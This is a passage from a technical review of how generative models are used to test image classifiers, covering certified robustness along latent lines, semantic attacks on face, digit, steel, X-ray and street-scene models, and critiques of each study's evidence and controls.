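A search can miss failures, but a certificate is a proof that none exist within a specified set of images. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) certify all the images along a line between two latent codes. For example, they encode a photograph of a face and its mirror image. The codes between these two produce images of the head at intermediate angles, and the aim is to prove that a classifier gives the same answer for all of them.

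Their method, ApproxLine, follows the line through every layer of the decoder and the classifier. Many layers replace negative numbers with zero, which bends the line wherever a number changes sign. Tracking every bend would be exact, but the number of segments can grow exponentially, so ApproxLine replaces groups of short neighbouring segments with boxes that enclose them. The boxes also contain points that aren't on the line, so the method may fail to prove some true claims, but any claim it does prove is correct.

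The method also tracks what share of the original line each segment or box represents. Suppose a box representing 60% of the line lies entirely within the correct class, while a segment representing the other 40% crosses the decision boundary. The classifier is then right on at least 60% of the line, and splitting the segment at the boundary gives the exact share.

Mirman and colleagues applied this to a network that detects 40 attributes in CelebA faces. For one face and its mirror image, they proved that at least 32 of the 40 answers stayed correct along the whole line. For another face, they moved the code in the direction of "moustache" and proved that 30 answers didn't change, including those for "bald" and "young". The "no beard" answer stayed the same for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line.

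These figures are extremely precise, but each applies to one line for one face. The certificate removes the need to assume that the search misses nothing, but it doesn't cover a different person, a code slightly to one side of the line, or a photograph of the same person turning their head.

How well the results apply to real images also depends on whether the generator draws what the tester intended. Mirman and colleagues point out that the method can check a classifier with a trusted generator, or a generator with a trusted classifier. If the tester trusts neither, it shows only whether the two are consistent with each other. In the "no beard" result, for example, a face that gains a moustache may no longer count as having no beard, so the classifier could be right to change its answer.

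Wong and Kolter certify a larger set around each image with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and uses the most common prediction. They apply it to the latent code, so the guarantee covers every code within a certain distance and holds with high probability. However, the guarantee still applies to the generator's version of a corrupted image, which differs slightly from the actual one. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the average approximation error was 0.005. If this is a mean squared error per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical pixel is off by about 18 of 255 levels, more than twice the 8 levels that pixel attacks commonly use. A classifier certified on every foggy image in the set could therefore still mislabel the actual foggy image.

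## Faces, digits, industrial parts and medical scans

A generator covers a domain most easily when every image shows one kind of object, framed in much the same way. Faces, handwritten digits, close-ups of steel and chest X-rays all meet this condition, but they aren't equally suitable for testing, because they differ in how much training data exists and in who can tell whether an edit has changed the correct label.

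### Faces

Faces became the standard case for practical reasons. The eyes are always in roughly the same place in CelebA's photographs, so a generator trained on them doesn't have to learn where the face is. Each photograph has 40 attribute labels, from which a conditional generator can learn its controls. GANs could also generate convincing faces well before convincing street scenes.

CelebA contains only celebrities, many of them posing for a camera. Its only label for skin tone is "pale skin". It has no labels for head pose, lighting or face masks, so a search over its attributes can't target failures that depend on them.

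Some of the labelled attributes are also hard to separate. In CelebA, lipstick correlates with "female", beards with "male" and grey hair with age, so a generator is trained on few examples of one without the other.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis*, tried to find out which attributes make a face model fail. They trained AttGAN on CelebA with 15 attributes. Their search then changes the attribute values $a$ and the pixels of the input photograph $x$ together:

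$$a_i=a_{i-1}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_a L),\qquad x_i=x_{i-1}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L),$$

where $L$ is the target model's loss and $\eta$ is the step size. Limits keep the attributes between 0 and 1 and the pixel changes small. After $T$ steps, AttGAN redraws the face from the altered photograph and attributes. The sensitivity to each attribute is the average distance it moved over $N$ faces,

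$$s=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\bigl|a_T^{(p)}-a_1^{(p)}\bigr|,$$

and a histogram shows these values side by side. On 10,000 faces, lipstick and beard had the tallest bars for a male/female classifier. For two networks that mark points on a face, moustache and glasses ranked high, while hair colour and sex ranked low.

Luo and colleagues use the histogram to show which attributes make a model fail, but it only measures how far the search moves each attribute. The update uses only the sign of the gradient, so an attribute that barely affects the classifier moves as far in one step as one that affects it strongly. A bar's height depends on how consistently the gradient points one way and how much room the attribute has to move. Most men in CelebA start at 0 for lipstick and many women start at 1, so the search can usually move lipstick in the direction that harms a male/female classifier. Lipstick's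 tall bar may therefore partly reflect who wears lipstick in CelebA. Searching one attribute at a time gave a similar histogram, but that search used the same measure.

A separate experiment did count misclassified images. The table shows the share of faces that each classifier got wrong.

| Change to the image | Eyeglasses | Goatee | Age | Sideburns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttGAN's copy) | 0.02% | 3.49% | 0.15% | 3.32% |
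| Pixels only | 1.83% | 13.58% | 6.10% | 12.51% |
| Attributes only | 32.67% | 83.59% | 90.90% | 67.97% |
| Pixels and attributes | 68.20% | 90.51% | 90.38% | 87.08% |

The first row provides the control missing from Joshi and colleagues' AttGAN results. It suggests that AttGAN's copies can be good enough for this kind of test, at least with these classifiers. Attribute changes account for most of the errors, although adding pixel changes doubles the success rate against the eyeglasses classifier. The search took 200 steps of 0.25/255, so no attribute could move by more than a fifth of its range. A face misclassified after the search increases "moustache" may therefore show very little moustache.

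The eyeglasses column is the easiest to interpret, because changing hair colour, lipstick or age can't change whether someone is wearing glasses. It also has the lowest success rate for attribute changes alone. The goatee and sideburns results are more doubtful. AttGAN's controls include "moustache" and "no beard", which could add or remove a goatee, and then a changed prediction would be correct. Male/female classifiers have the same problem, as with the moustaches in Joshi's AttGAN tests.

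Luo and colleagues also trained classifiers on the adversarial faces and tested them on real photographs. When only 1% of 30,000 training faces had glasses, adding adversarial images raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 90.2% to 94.3%. AttGAN had been trained on all of CelebA, so it could supply information about glasses that the small training set lacked. An eyeglasses classifier already trained on the full CelebA training set did not improve, and its accuracy went from 99.63% to 99.52%.

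Face testing is usable now if the attribute doesn't affect the correct label, such as adding glasses to see whether a smile detector fails. The tester should still check the copies and have people review the failures. Newer generators, such as the one in DiffEx, can also make good copies. The results are much harder to trust when the target is sex or age. The evidence on face verification systems is also weak, because SemanticAdv's high success rates came mostly from its search rather than the attributes.

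### Digits and steel surfaces

Generators produce good handwritten digits, and anyone who can read digits can check the labels. But a small edit can turn one digit into another, and this happened often in Maryam and colleagues' tests.

In *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022) looked for general conditions under which a digit classifier fails, rather than individual failures. They added both blur and noise to half of the MNIST digits, then trained StyleGAN2 on the whole set. It reached a very low FID of 1.63, although FID uses ImageNet features, which aren't well suited to digits.

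StyleGAN2 turns its latent code into a longer list of numbers, called styles, which control the features in each layer. Le Coz and colleagues score style number $j$ by

$$\text{score}_j=\text{mean over images of }\;\frac{\partial\, C_y(G(s))}{\partial s_j},$$

where $s$ is the list of styles, $G$ the generator and $C_y$ the classifier's score for the true class. They then start from an average digit and change one high-scoring style until the classifier's confidence in the true class falls to 50%. Of the ten most influential styles, three added noise, three deformed the digit, three hid part of it and one made it fainter. Nobody had labelled these features in advance, so the researchers named them by looking at the images.

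This gives a tester a short list of conditions to check, including some, such as deformed strokes, that are hard to produce with ordinary image filters. The list can miss conditions, for example when thicker strokes harm the classifier on some digits and thinner strokes on others, because the positive and negative gradients cancel in the average. Computing the score separately for each class helps, and Le Coz and colleagues also compute it this way. A person still has to check the deforming styles, because a deformed 3 may no longer be a 3.

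Li, Jiang and Ma (2024), in *Transcending Adversarial Perturbations*, tested their method on digits and on a dataset of 1,800 photographs of hot-rolled steel strip with six types of surface defect. Their GAN takes a noise code, a class label and two other numbers, which it learns to associate with visible features without attribute labels. In a second stage of training, the generator also learns to make images that the target classifier, MobileNet-V2, gets wrong. The search starts from the generator's copy of an image and tries values of the two numbers increasingly far from the original ones until the classifier makes an error.

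The attack succeeded on 88.6% of digits and 86.0% of steel images. In one example, a gap opens in the lower left of a 0, and when the gap reaches a certain width, MobileNet-V2 labels the digit 7. A 0 with its lower left missing does look rather like a 7, though Li and colleagues present the result as a weakness in the classifier. They report no human check of the labels.

Their transfer results make it more likely that the digits' true labels changed. A second classifier, ResNet-18, also misclassified images from 87.8% of the digits, so about 99% of the images that fooled MobileNet-V2 also fooled ResNet-18. Both classifiers are more than 99% accurate on ordinary digits. The two networks might share a weakness, but such a consistent one would be unusual. By contrast, other classifiers correctly labelled most of the digits whose labels Song and colleagues' workers had confirmed. For steel,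 about 88% of the images that fooled MobileNet-V2 also fooled ResNet-18.

Adversarial training on pixel attacks barely reduced the attack's success rate on digits, from 88.6% to 87.3%. One would also expect this result if many of the images no longer showed the original digit.

Labels are harder to judge for steel. In Li and colleagues' example, the classifier's prediction depends on the depth of a defect called "patches", and a crowd worker would not know how deep a patch can be before an inspector classifies it as something else. The dataset is also small, so the generator has few examples of each defect, and the images are only 64 by 64 pixels.

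Digits are useful for developing and comparing test methods because their labels are easy to check. A digit classifier can be tested this way now, but only if people check every misclassified image. For industrial defects, the method is still experimental. A manufacturer could try it with a generator trained on its own parts and its own inspectors as judges, but Li and colleagues' success rate is not evidence that real defects would go undetected.

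### Errors that edits introduce in X-rays

Label preservation matters more for medical scans, because an edit can add or remove the sign of disease that the classifier should detect. Training data are often scarce, and crowd workers can't tell what a scan shows. Data are less scarce for chest X-rays, which have large public collections. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained the text-to-image diffusion model in *RadEdit* on 487,680 chest X-rays.

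Even that model made unwanted changes when it edited an X-ray from text alone. In one task, it had to remove a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat this with a tube called a chest drain, so the two usually appear together in the training images. When the model removed the pneumothorax, it could remove the drain too. The resulting image can't be used to test whether a classifier responds to the disease or to the drain.

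Text-only edits also moved the edges of the lungs. To measure this, Pérez-García and colleagues edited images of healthy lungs to add fluid, then ran a network that outlines the lungs. Its outlines overlapped with the correct ones by 95.5 out of 100 on the original images, but only by about 80 after text-only edits, although the correct outline should not have changed.

RadEdit prevents much of this with two masks. The edit mask marks where the change should happen, and the keep mask marks what must stay the same, such as the drain. At each denoising step, the model predicts the noise with the prompt, $\epsilon_c$, and without it, $\epsilon_\varnothing$, and combines them as

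$$\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+w\,m_{\mathrm{edit}}\odot(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing),$$

so the prompt acts only inside the edit mask $m_{\mathrm{edit}}$, with strength $w$. The method then copies the original image, at the same noise level, back into the area under the keep mask. The area outside both masks can adjust slightly, which avoids a visible seam. With RadEdit, the lung overlap was 93.9.

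Someone has to supply the masks. An earlier method, DiffEdit, predicts its own, but its pneumothorax masks scored only 18.4 out of 100 for overlap with hand-drawn ones and often included the chest drain.

Pérez-García and colleagues then tested pairs of classifiers, one trained on data with a known shortcut and one trained to avoid it. Every edit removes the disease from the image, so the correct answer is always "no disease".

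| Target classifier | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, healthy and ill patients from different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, both from the same source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax, drains mostly seen with the disease | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, also trained to locate the disease and the drain | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The second classifier in each pair is a useful control, because it should also have failed if the edits had left traces of disease or badly damaged the images. The real test sets contain both ill and healthy patients, so the drop from one column to the other does not measure the shortcut exactly. The very large difference between the two classifiers on the same edited images is better evidence.

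These results probably apply to real X-rays, because earlier studies had found both shortcuts there. The test therefore confirmed only known weaknesses. It also provided 628 images of a drain without a pneumothorax, while the real test set had only 16.

The control result was less clear for networks that outline the lungs. Adding a pacemaker lowered overlap by 12.4 points for one network and by 8.2 for a network trained on more varied patients. Part of the drop may come from the edits themselves, or pacemakers may make the task harder. Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that RadEdit can't guarantee edits free of unwanted changes, and that the automatic score they used to filter out bad edits doesn't detect the artefacts of the earlier methods.

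A more recent system, RadCF, also edits chest X-rays. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) report in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* that its images can reveal when a classifier relies on shortcuts and help reduce that reliance.

### An artefact test for edited X-rays

Neural networks can detect a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, but human readers can't. In *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025) tested whether diagnostic classifiers' outputs change when only this attribute changes.

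Their method encodes the X-ray, shifts the code to remove information about race, and uses a diffusion model to redraw the image conditioned on a chosen race. It then uses a statistical test to compare the classifier's answers across the versions. Because the method doesn't search for adversarial images, the result describes the classifier's average behaviour rather than its behaviour on the worst image someone can find.

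The edited images could still contain artefacts that affect the diagnosis. To check, Ma and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 to tell 2,500 real images from 2,500 edited ones. They measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a random edited image a higher "edited" score than a random real one. Chance is 0.5, and the AUC was 0.51 to 0.52 when the race stayed the same and 0.54 to 0.58 when it changed.

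These are good results, but the test used only healthy patients, so it can't show whether the generator preserves signs of disease. A detector with more training data might do better, and Odunlami and colleagues' detector separated photographs from generated animals almost perfectly. A low AUC also doesn't establish that the label is unchanged, because a scan with a tumour cleanly removed would look like any other healthy scan.

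The test flagged about 96% of the biased classifiers on two chest X-ray datasets. It also flagged about 15% of the least biased ones, some of which may have had a slight bias. Nobody knows the true bias of these classifiers, so Ma and colleagues estimated it from the same generator's codes. The figures therefore partly measure the method's consistency with itself. In a simulation where they knew the true bias, the test flagged 96.1% of biased models and 22.0% of nearly unbiased ones.

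Ma and colleagues recommend that radiologists examine the edited images, though their main experiments don't include this check. A radiologist could confirm that the signs of disease are unchanged but not that the race edit worked, so the tester still depends on another network to check the edit.

### What radiologists see in generated scans

Schuit, Parra and Besa (2025), in *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays*, asked one experienced radiologist and two residents to judge 160 real chest X-rays, 160 from a GAN and 160 from a diffusion model. When the readers saw a real and a generated image side by side, they declined to say which was generated in about 42% of cases. When they did choose, they were right only 50.4% of the time.

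The images did much worse on content. The table shows how often the readers' judgment that a finding was present or absent matched the label or the prompt.

| Finding | Present: real | Present: GAN | Present: diffusion | Absent: real | Absent: GAN | Absent: diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung tissue | 48% | 40% | 92% | 63% | 79% | 22% |
| Enlarged heart | 85% | 93% | 100% | 70% | 80% | 53% |
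| Lung opacity | 42% | 7% | 27% | 93% | 93% | 62% |
| Fluid around the lung | 70% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 98% | 98% |

When the prompt used "No" to rule out collapsed lung tissue, the readers still saw it in 78% of the diffusion model's images. This resembles the trouble text-to-image models have with "without pillows", although "No" worked almost perfectly for fluid around the lung. A classifier that detects disease in such an image may be right even though its answer contradicts the prompt.

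The readers were also an imperfect reference, since they saw lung opacity in only 42% of the real images labelled as having it. Schuit and colleagues partly blame the low resolution of 256 by 256 pixels and the readers' inability to adjust the contrast. Each group contained only about 20 images, so small differences in the table mean little.

Two studies use larger panels or stricter designs. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026), two radiologists rated generated X-rays separately for realism and for agreement with the written findings, with a few real X-rays hidden among them. They could also mark an image as impossible to assess. Only 4 of the 92 sets of images went to both radiologists, too few to measure how often they agree. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026),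 which removes lesions from breast X-rays, had six radiologists assess 100 of the edited images. The paper suggests that some of the flaws they noticed were already in the source images.

Judging an edit also requires a comparison with the original. Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, had two readers assess 240 requests to add or remove a finding, without knowing which method had made each image. An edit counted as valid only if it made the requested change, left other findings alone and didn't damage the image. After disagreements were settled, 93.3% were valid. Afaq and Raza don't call the readers radiologists in their description of the assessment, and a reader's expertise matters for subtle findings. The edits also didn't come from an adversarial search.

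For chest X-rays, the method can already be used to check for a suspected shortcut, such as a classifier's reliance on drains. The tester needs masks for the areas to edit and the areas that must stay the same, a second classifier without the shortcut as a control, and radiologists to read the misclassified images at full resolution. An open-ended search for new failures isn't ready for use, because the correct diagnosis could have changed in any image it finds. Even the narrower test needs more evidence before testers can rely on it for mammograms and other scans.

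## Street scenes and everyday objects

A face in CelebA fills most of the frame, but a photograph of a street may contain twenty objects in almost any arrangement. If a generator draws each object correctly 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, only 67% of scenes with twenty objects are free of mistakes. Likewise, a generator that can produce 95% of the variation in each of ten objects covers only about 60% of their combinations. The missing objects may include those needed for a test of a driving model, since the GAN for church images that Bau and colleagues examined drew too few people and cars.

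### Early tests on street scenes

Qiu and colleagues extended SemanticAdv to street scenes by replacing the attribute list with a layout, a map that labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. They pick a pedestrian in a photograph and add a car nearby in the layout. The search then blends the generator's features for the old and new layouts, as it does for faces, until the target segmentation network makes the intended mistake.

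Layouts have an advantage for testing because the new layout also specifies what each part of the image should show. If it has a person where the classifier labels the area as road, either the classifier missed the person or the generator didn't draw one.

The main paper illustrates this attack with two pictures but reports no success rate. In one, the classifier misses a pedestrian who is still visible beside the added car. In the other, it labels a cyclist as a pedestrian. The pictures show that such failures can occur, but not how often, or whether the car causes them. As with the faces, the search can adjust a very large number of blending weights. A tester would first need to add the same car without a search and check whether the pedestrian still disappears from the output.

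Joshi and colleagues trained AttGAN on the time-of-day labels of BDD100k, a collection of 100,000 street scenes from US cities. Their supplement shows images of cars that the classifier mistook for trucks or traffic signs, but they give no error rates for these images. Time of day is a sensible attribute to test, because a car is still a car at night. But if the edit makes the picture so dark that people can't tell a car from a truck, the classifier's answer isn't clearly a failure.

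### Repainting one object in a photograph

The best early evidence on scenes comes from *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation* (2020). Shetty, Fritz and Schiele change a single object in a photograph and leave the rest nearly untouched. They target YOLOv3, a detector that draws a box around each object and names it.

Their generator separates an object's shape from its appearance. One encoder divides the object into parts and keeps only a yes-or-no mask for each part, so it can't pass on colour or texture. Another encoder computes one appearance vector per part. To edit a cow in a photograph, the method removes the cow, fills the hole, and pastes in a new cow with the same shape but a different appearance.

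When the search could choose any appearance vector, it often found unrealistic images that fooled the detector. Shetty and colleagues therefore take $n$ other cows from real photographs and restrict the search to mixtures of their appearances. For part $k$, the new appearance is

$$V_k=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_k^{j}\,V_k^{j},\qquad \alpha_k^{j}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_k^{j}=1,$$

where $V_k^j$ is the appearance of that part in the $j$-th cow. The search adjusts only the weights $\alpha$, so it has one number per part for each cow. Since each part has its own weights, the new cow can have the head of one animal and the body of another. Ten gradient steps are enough.

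The table shows the results on about 37,000 images from COCO, a collection of photographs with 80 types of everyday object. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections. It is averaged over the types and has a maximum of 100.

| Edit | mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2 |
| Appearance of one object | 62.4 |
| Appearance and position of one object | 59.5 |
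| Appearance and position of two objects | 46.5 |

Shetty and colleagues describe the last result as a 57% drop, but 46.5 is 57% of the original score, so the drop is 43%.

The starting score of 81.2 is also misleading because the detector was trained on these photographs. Its mAP on ordinary COCO test photographs is only 46.1. Repainting turns a familiar photograph into a new one, so even a harmless repainting might have lowered the score. Without a control score on objects that the generator has redrawn with their original appearance, we can't tell how much of the 18.8-point drop from the first edit comes from the search.

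The paper also counts an edit as successful if it lowers the detector's confidence at all. By that measure, 75% of the edits to a single object's appearance succeeded, and confidence also fell for 59% of the other objects in the same photographs. If confidence changed at random, it would fall about half the time, so the 59% is weak evidence that the edits harmed detection of the other objects.

The human check is more convincing. Three people judged whether each of 250 edited objects belonged to its stated class, and the majority said yes for 93%, compared with 99% for real objects. The raters weren't simply agreeing with every label, since they accepted only 11% of objects whose labels had been deliberately shuffled. However, the paper doesn't say that all 250 were detector failures. In *DILLEMA*, apparent failures were less likely than random edits to keep their label, so the rate among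 detector failures could be lower than 93%.

Raters also scored how typical each object looked. Most real objects scored 4 or 5 out of 5, while most edited ones scored between 2 and 3. The detector was right on more than 70% of the most typical real objects but on only 35% to 40% of real objects that scored between 1 and 3. This suggests that the edits exploit the detector's trouble with unusual-looking objects, which also affects its accuracy on real photographs.

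Some of the pictured failures depend on the surroundings. In one, the search turns a dog white, and the detector labels it a sheep because sheep stand nearby. Other edits make a frisbee blend into the background, which could make it hard for people to find too. The raters wouldn't have noticed this difficulty, since they saw a box around the object.

Training the detector on the edited images raised its mAP on photographs of objects in unusual situations from 38.8 to 40.8. When Shetty and colleagues removed the requirement that edited appearances be mixtures of real ones, training on the resulting images lowered the mAP to 37.9. The requirement therefore seems to exclude many images that would be useless as tests.

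The attack was harder on BDD100k's driving photographs, where the search often had to make large, unrealistic changes before the detector confused two of the ten classes. Shetty and colleagues think this is because the classes are so different. Another possible reason is that their generator was trained on COCO, not on driving photographs. The images were more realistic when the search only had to make the detector miss an object, and training on these images raised mAP from 50.7 to 51.4. The human ratings and the scores under attack come from COCO, so they don't show how well the method tests a driving system.

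### From a list of attributes to a failure

Text-to-image models removed the need for a dataset with attribute labels. To test how a classifier handles dogs in the rain, a tester can type "dog" and "raining", whereas AttGAN could only learn rain from photographs labelled as rainy. The difficulty now is choosing which of all the combinations that words can describe to test.

In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024) show how to search these combinations without generating images for all of them. They test a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Because 119 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, they add up the classifier's probabilities for those breeds and check only whether it predicts a dog. On ImageNet's own photographs, it is right more than 99% of the time.

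The pipeline has five steps:

1. The tester lists the attributes. Here there are four kinds of weather, seven locations, day or night, eight colours and three viewpoints, which makes 1,344 combinations. Removing impossible ones, such as sunshine at night, leaves 1,032.
2. A template turns each combination into a prompt, such as a side view of a brown dog in the city on a sunny day.
3. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates images from the prompt. CLIP then compares each image with all 1,032 prompts, and the image stays in the test only if its own prompt is the best match. This continues until there are 50 images.
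4. The target classifier labels the 50 images, which gives its accuracy for that combination.
5. A simple model predicts the accuracy of the untested combinations from the results so far, and the search moves on to the one that looks worst.

The last step is a form of Bayesian optimisation, a family of search methods for when each measurement takes a lot of time or computation. Le Coz and colleagues start with ten random combinations of attributes and then use Lasso, a linear regression that drops attributes with little effect. If the classifier has done badly on blue dogs and on night scenes, Lasso predicts that it will do even worse on blue dogs at night.

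To compare search methods, Le Coz and colleagues first tested all 1,032 combinations, which took about 200 hours on one graphics processor. The Bayesian search found the worst tenth after about 300 combinations (according to a figure caption) or about 40% of them (according to the text), which is 60 to 83 hours at 12 minutes each. A genetic search was somewhat slower. Combinatorial testing, which chooses combinations so that every small group of attribute values appears at least once, was barely better than choosing at random.

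These savings make a larger test practical, but the search can miss some difficult combinations of attributes. A linear model can't predict that attributes which are harmless alone will cause trouble together, so it doesn't direct the search to those combinations.

The accuracies are imprecise because each is based on only 50 images. Accuracy is 98% for a white dog seen from the side at a sunny beach and 94% for the same dog in snow, a difference of two images. For a blue dog seen from behind in the mountains on a foggy night, accuracy is 66%, but the true figure could easily be anywhere between 52% and 78%. Some of the 103 worst combinations are probably among the worst only by chance, so a tester should generate new images for them before reporting a weakness.

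### What the CLIP filter lets through

CLIP has to pick the right prompt from 1,032 similar ones, which is demanding, and for some prompts the generator had to make hundreds of images before 50 passed. But all 1,032 prompts describe a dog, so the filter only checks which dog prompt fits the image best, not whether the image contains a dog. An unrecognisable animal can pass if the colour, weather and viewpoint seem right, and if the classifier then labelled it "not a dog", that would count as an error.

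Some attributes were still wrong after filtering. Le Coz and colleagues report that the viewpoint sometimes differed from the one requested, and that nearly all images of a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night looked like cartoons, while the same prompt with snow gave ordinary-looking pictures. Low accuracy on the rainy images would therefore reflect the generator's cartoonish output more than the effect of rain.

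The prompts also produced objects that nobody asked for, such as sunglasses on dogs at the beach and umbrellas with dogs in the rain. ImageNet has classes for both objects, and the classifier has learned to give each image one label. If it labels a dog under an umbrella "umbrella", the pipeline counts this defensible label as an error. The tester might then conclude that rain caused the error when the umbrella did. Adding "no umbrella" to the prompt may not help because text-to-image models handle negation badly. A better check is to compare error rates on rainy images with and without umbrellas.

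This kind of leakage is harder to avoid in generated images than in edited photographs. Shetty and colleagues keep the original background, but a new prompt can change the dog, the scene and the composition at once. Averaging over 50 images removes random differences between them, but not the effect of the umbrellas, because the generator adds them along with the rain.

Le Coz and colleagues argue that, because Lasso predicts accuracy well, the attributes explain the classifier's failures. But a generator that draws blue dogs badly would produce the same pattern, and Lasso can't separate the generator's effect on accuracy from the classifier's.

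Their paper reports misclassified images and shows examples that clearly depict dogs, but it doesn't report people checking the failures. To confirm them, a tester would ask people what each misclassified image shows. The tester would also need to check the correctly classified images, since otherwise the error rate would be wrong. Suppose that 17 of 50 images are misclassified, and that people reject ten of these and three of the other 33 because they don't show the intended object. The error rate is then 7 out of 37, or 19%, instead of 34%.

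The choice of attributes also affects how relevant the results are. A quarter of the combinations involve green or blue dogs. People may well agree that such an image shows a dog, but a classifier's owner who expects only ordinary photographs has little reason to care how it is classified.

### Aircraft, counts and positions

An error by the generator may make the prompt's label wrong if the label depends on the detail that changed. For example, an aircraft with the wrong number of engines may no longer be the type named in the prompt, although a dog with a slightly wrong ear is still a dog.

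In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) measured how much such details matter when generated images serve as training data. They added noise to real photographs and used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to remove it. The resulting images keep most of the original content but pick up the generator's artefacts, which get stronger as more noise is added. They then trained CLIP's image network on these images and tested it on real photographs.

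Every level of artefacts lowered accuracy on aircraft types, but accuracy on ImageNet, whose classes are mostly much broader, hardly changed until the noise reached half its maximum strength. Slightly above that level, the generator began to damage the aircraft's engines and rear wheels, while a tabby cat was still recognisable as a cat.

This finding concerns training, and a classifier that learns poorly from such images might still label them correctly in a test. The images generated from text are more directly relevant. An Airbus A320 has one engine under each wing, but many of the images made for "Airbus A320" had the wrong engines or wheels. A target classifier that doesn't label one of these images "A320" may be right. As with the steel defects, only people who know the subject could tell.

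This problem persisted even though Geng and colleagues had automatically filtered the images, keeping only the 30% that CLIP scored as closest to their class name. It also affects some broad classes, such as "flute" in the ImageNet set, where the images showed the whole instrument incorrectly.

Counting engines is one example of a more general weakness. A layout can specify that a street has three cars and that the cyclist is to the left of the bus, but with a text prompt, these details depend on the generator. A tester who wants to check counts or positions should therefore have people confirm them in each image. CLIP doesn't seem reliable enough for this, since the viewpoint was sometimes wrong in the dog images even after filtering.

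Tests of everyday objects are usable now if the classes are broad and the attributes are easy to see. The strongest support comes from the teddy bears and pizzas in Maryam and colleagues' study, where people confirmed many of the diffusion model's failures. Testers should specify the variation they want in the prompt, particularly with newer generators, whose default pictures vary little. The method is still experimental for fine-grained classes because the generator often gets the details that define the class wrong.

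### Driving and robot scenes in 2026

*REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) tests vision-language models on questions about physical scenes, such as what a car will do next or whether a robot has grasped an object. Its platform, RedPhys, has 832 test cases, 65 of them about driving, and runs 12 attacks against 13 models.

For each case, a language-model agent picks a plausible wrong answer, and an image generator draws a target picture in which that answer would be right. If the picture doesn't show this clearly, the agent revises the prompt. After any revisions, two people checked 30% of the target pictures and found that 84.9% clearly showed what the agent had intended. The intended changes include different counts and positions, but the paper doesn't give a separate figure for these.

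Most of the attacks then alter the original picture so that other networks, such as CLIP, respond to it as they would to the target picture. The table shows the 13 models' average error rate.

| Method | What it changes | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Nothing | 32.9% |
| AdvEDM | Pixels, by up to 16 of 255 levels | 42.7% |
| ImageMix | Blends in the target picture at 30% strength | 44.8% |
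| AdvDiffVLM | The latent image in a diffusion model | 47.0% |
| AnyAttack | Pixels, by up to 16 of 255 levels | 49.9% |
| PromptInject | Only the text of the question | 64.8% |

AdvEDM is a pixel attack that tries to make a network respond as if something had been added to the scene, without drawing a new object that people would see. RedPhys nevertheless describes it as semantic editing, and groups it with AdvDiffVLM and AnyAttack as generation and editing attacks. Of the three, only AdvDiffVLM has no limit on how much it can change the pixels, and it is similar to the diffusion attacks that use a classifier's gradient.

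The models answer about a third of the questions incorrectly without any attack, and AdvEDM raises that error rate by only about 10 percentage points. It does worse than ImageMix, which involves no search. Lou and colleagues attribute this to AdvEDM's aim of leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. AdvDiffVLM adds about 14 points, only two more than ImageMix.

Some of these errors may not be model failures. ImageMix leaves in the image a faint copy of a scene for which the model's wrong answer would be correct, and people might hesitate over such a picture too. AdvDiffVLM does not limit how much the pixels can change, so the attack could also change the correct answer. Lou and colleagues had people check the target pictures and the safety of the answers, but they report no human check of the attacked images.

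Driving was one of the two domains with the highest error rates under attack. Those rates include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway, so the cause may be harder questions rather than more effective attacks. There are also only 65 driving cases, so each one changes a model's error rate by about 1.5 points.

Generated or edited street scenes are useful for finding suspected weaknesses in a driving system, but not yet for measuring how often it fails. The early attacks show pictures but don't report failure rates, Shetty's better evidence comes mostly from everyday photographs, and the RedPhys results don't depend on visible edits such as an added car. The GANs in the early studies are out of date, and a newer editor could probably insert a much more realistic car. Realism may still be a problem, because Gemini rejected more than half of the altered pictures in the 2026 study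 of synthetic environmental changes, perhaps too strictly.

A tester can check a suspected weakness on photographs more easily when the scene is common in existing driving datasets, such as pedestrians beside parked cars. For a pedestrian on a flooded road at night, there may be few photographs to check against, and the generator was probably trained on few as well.
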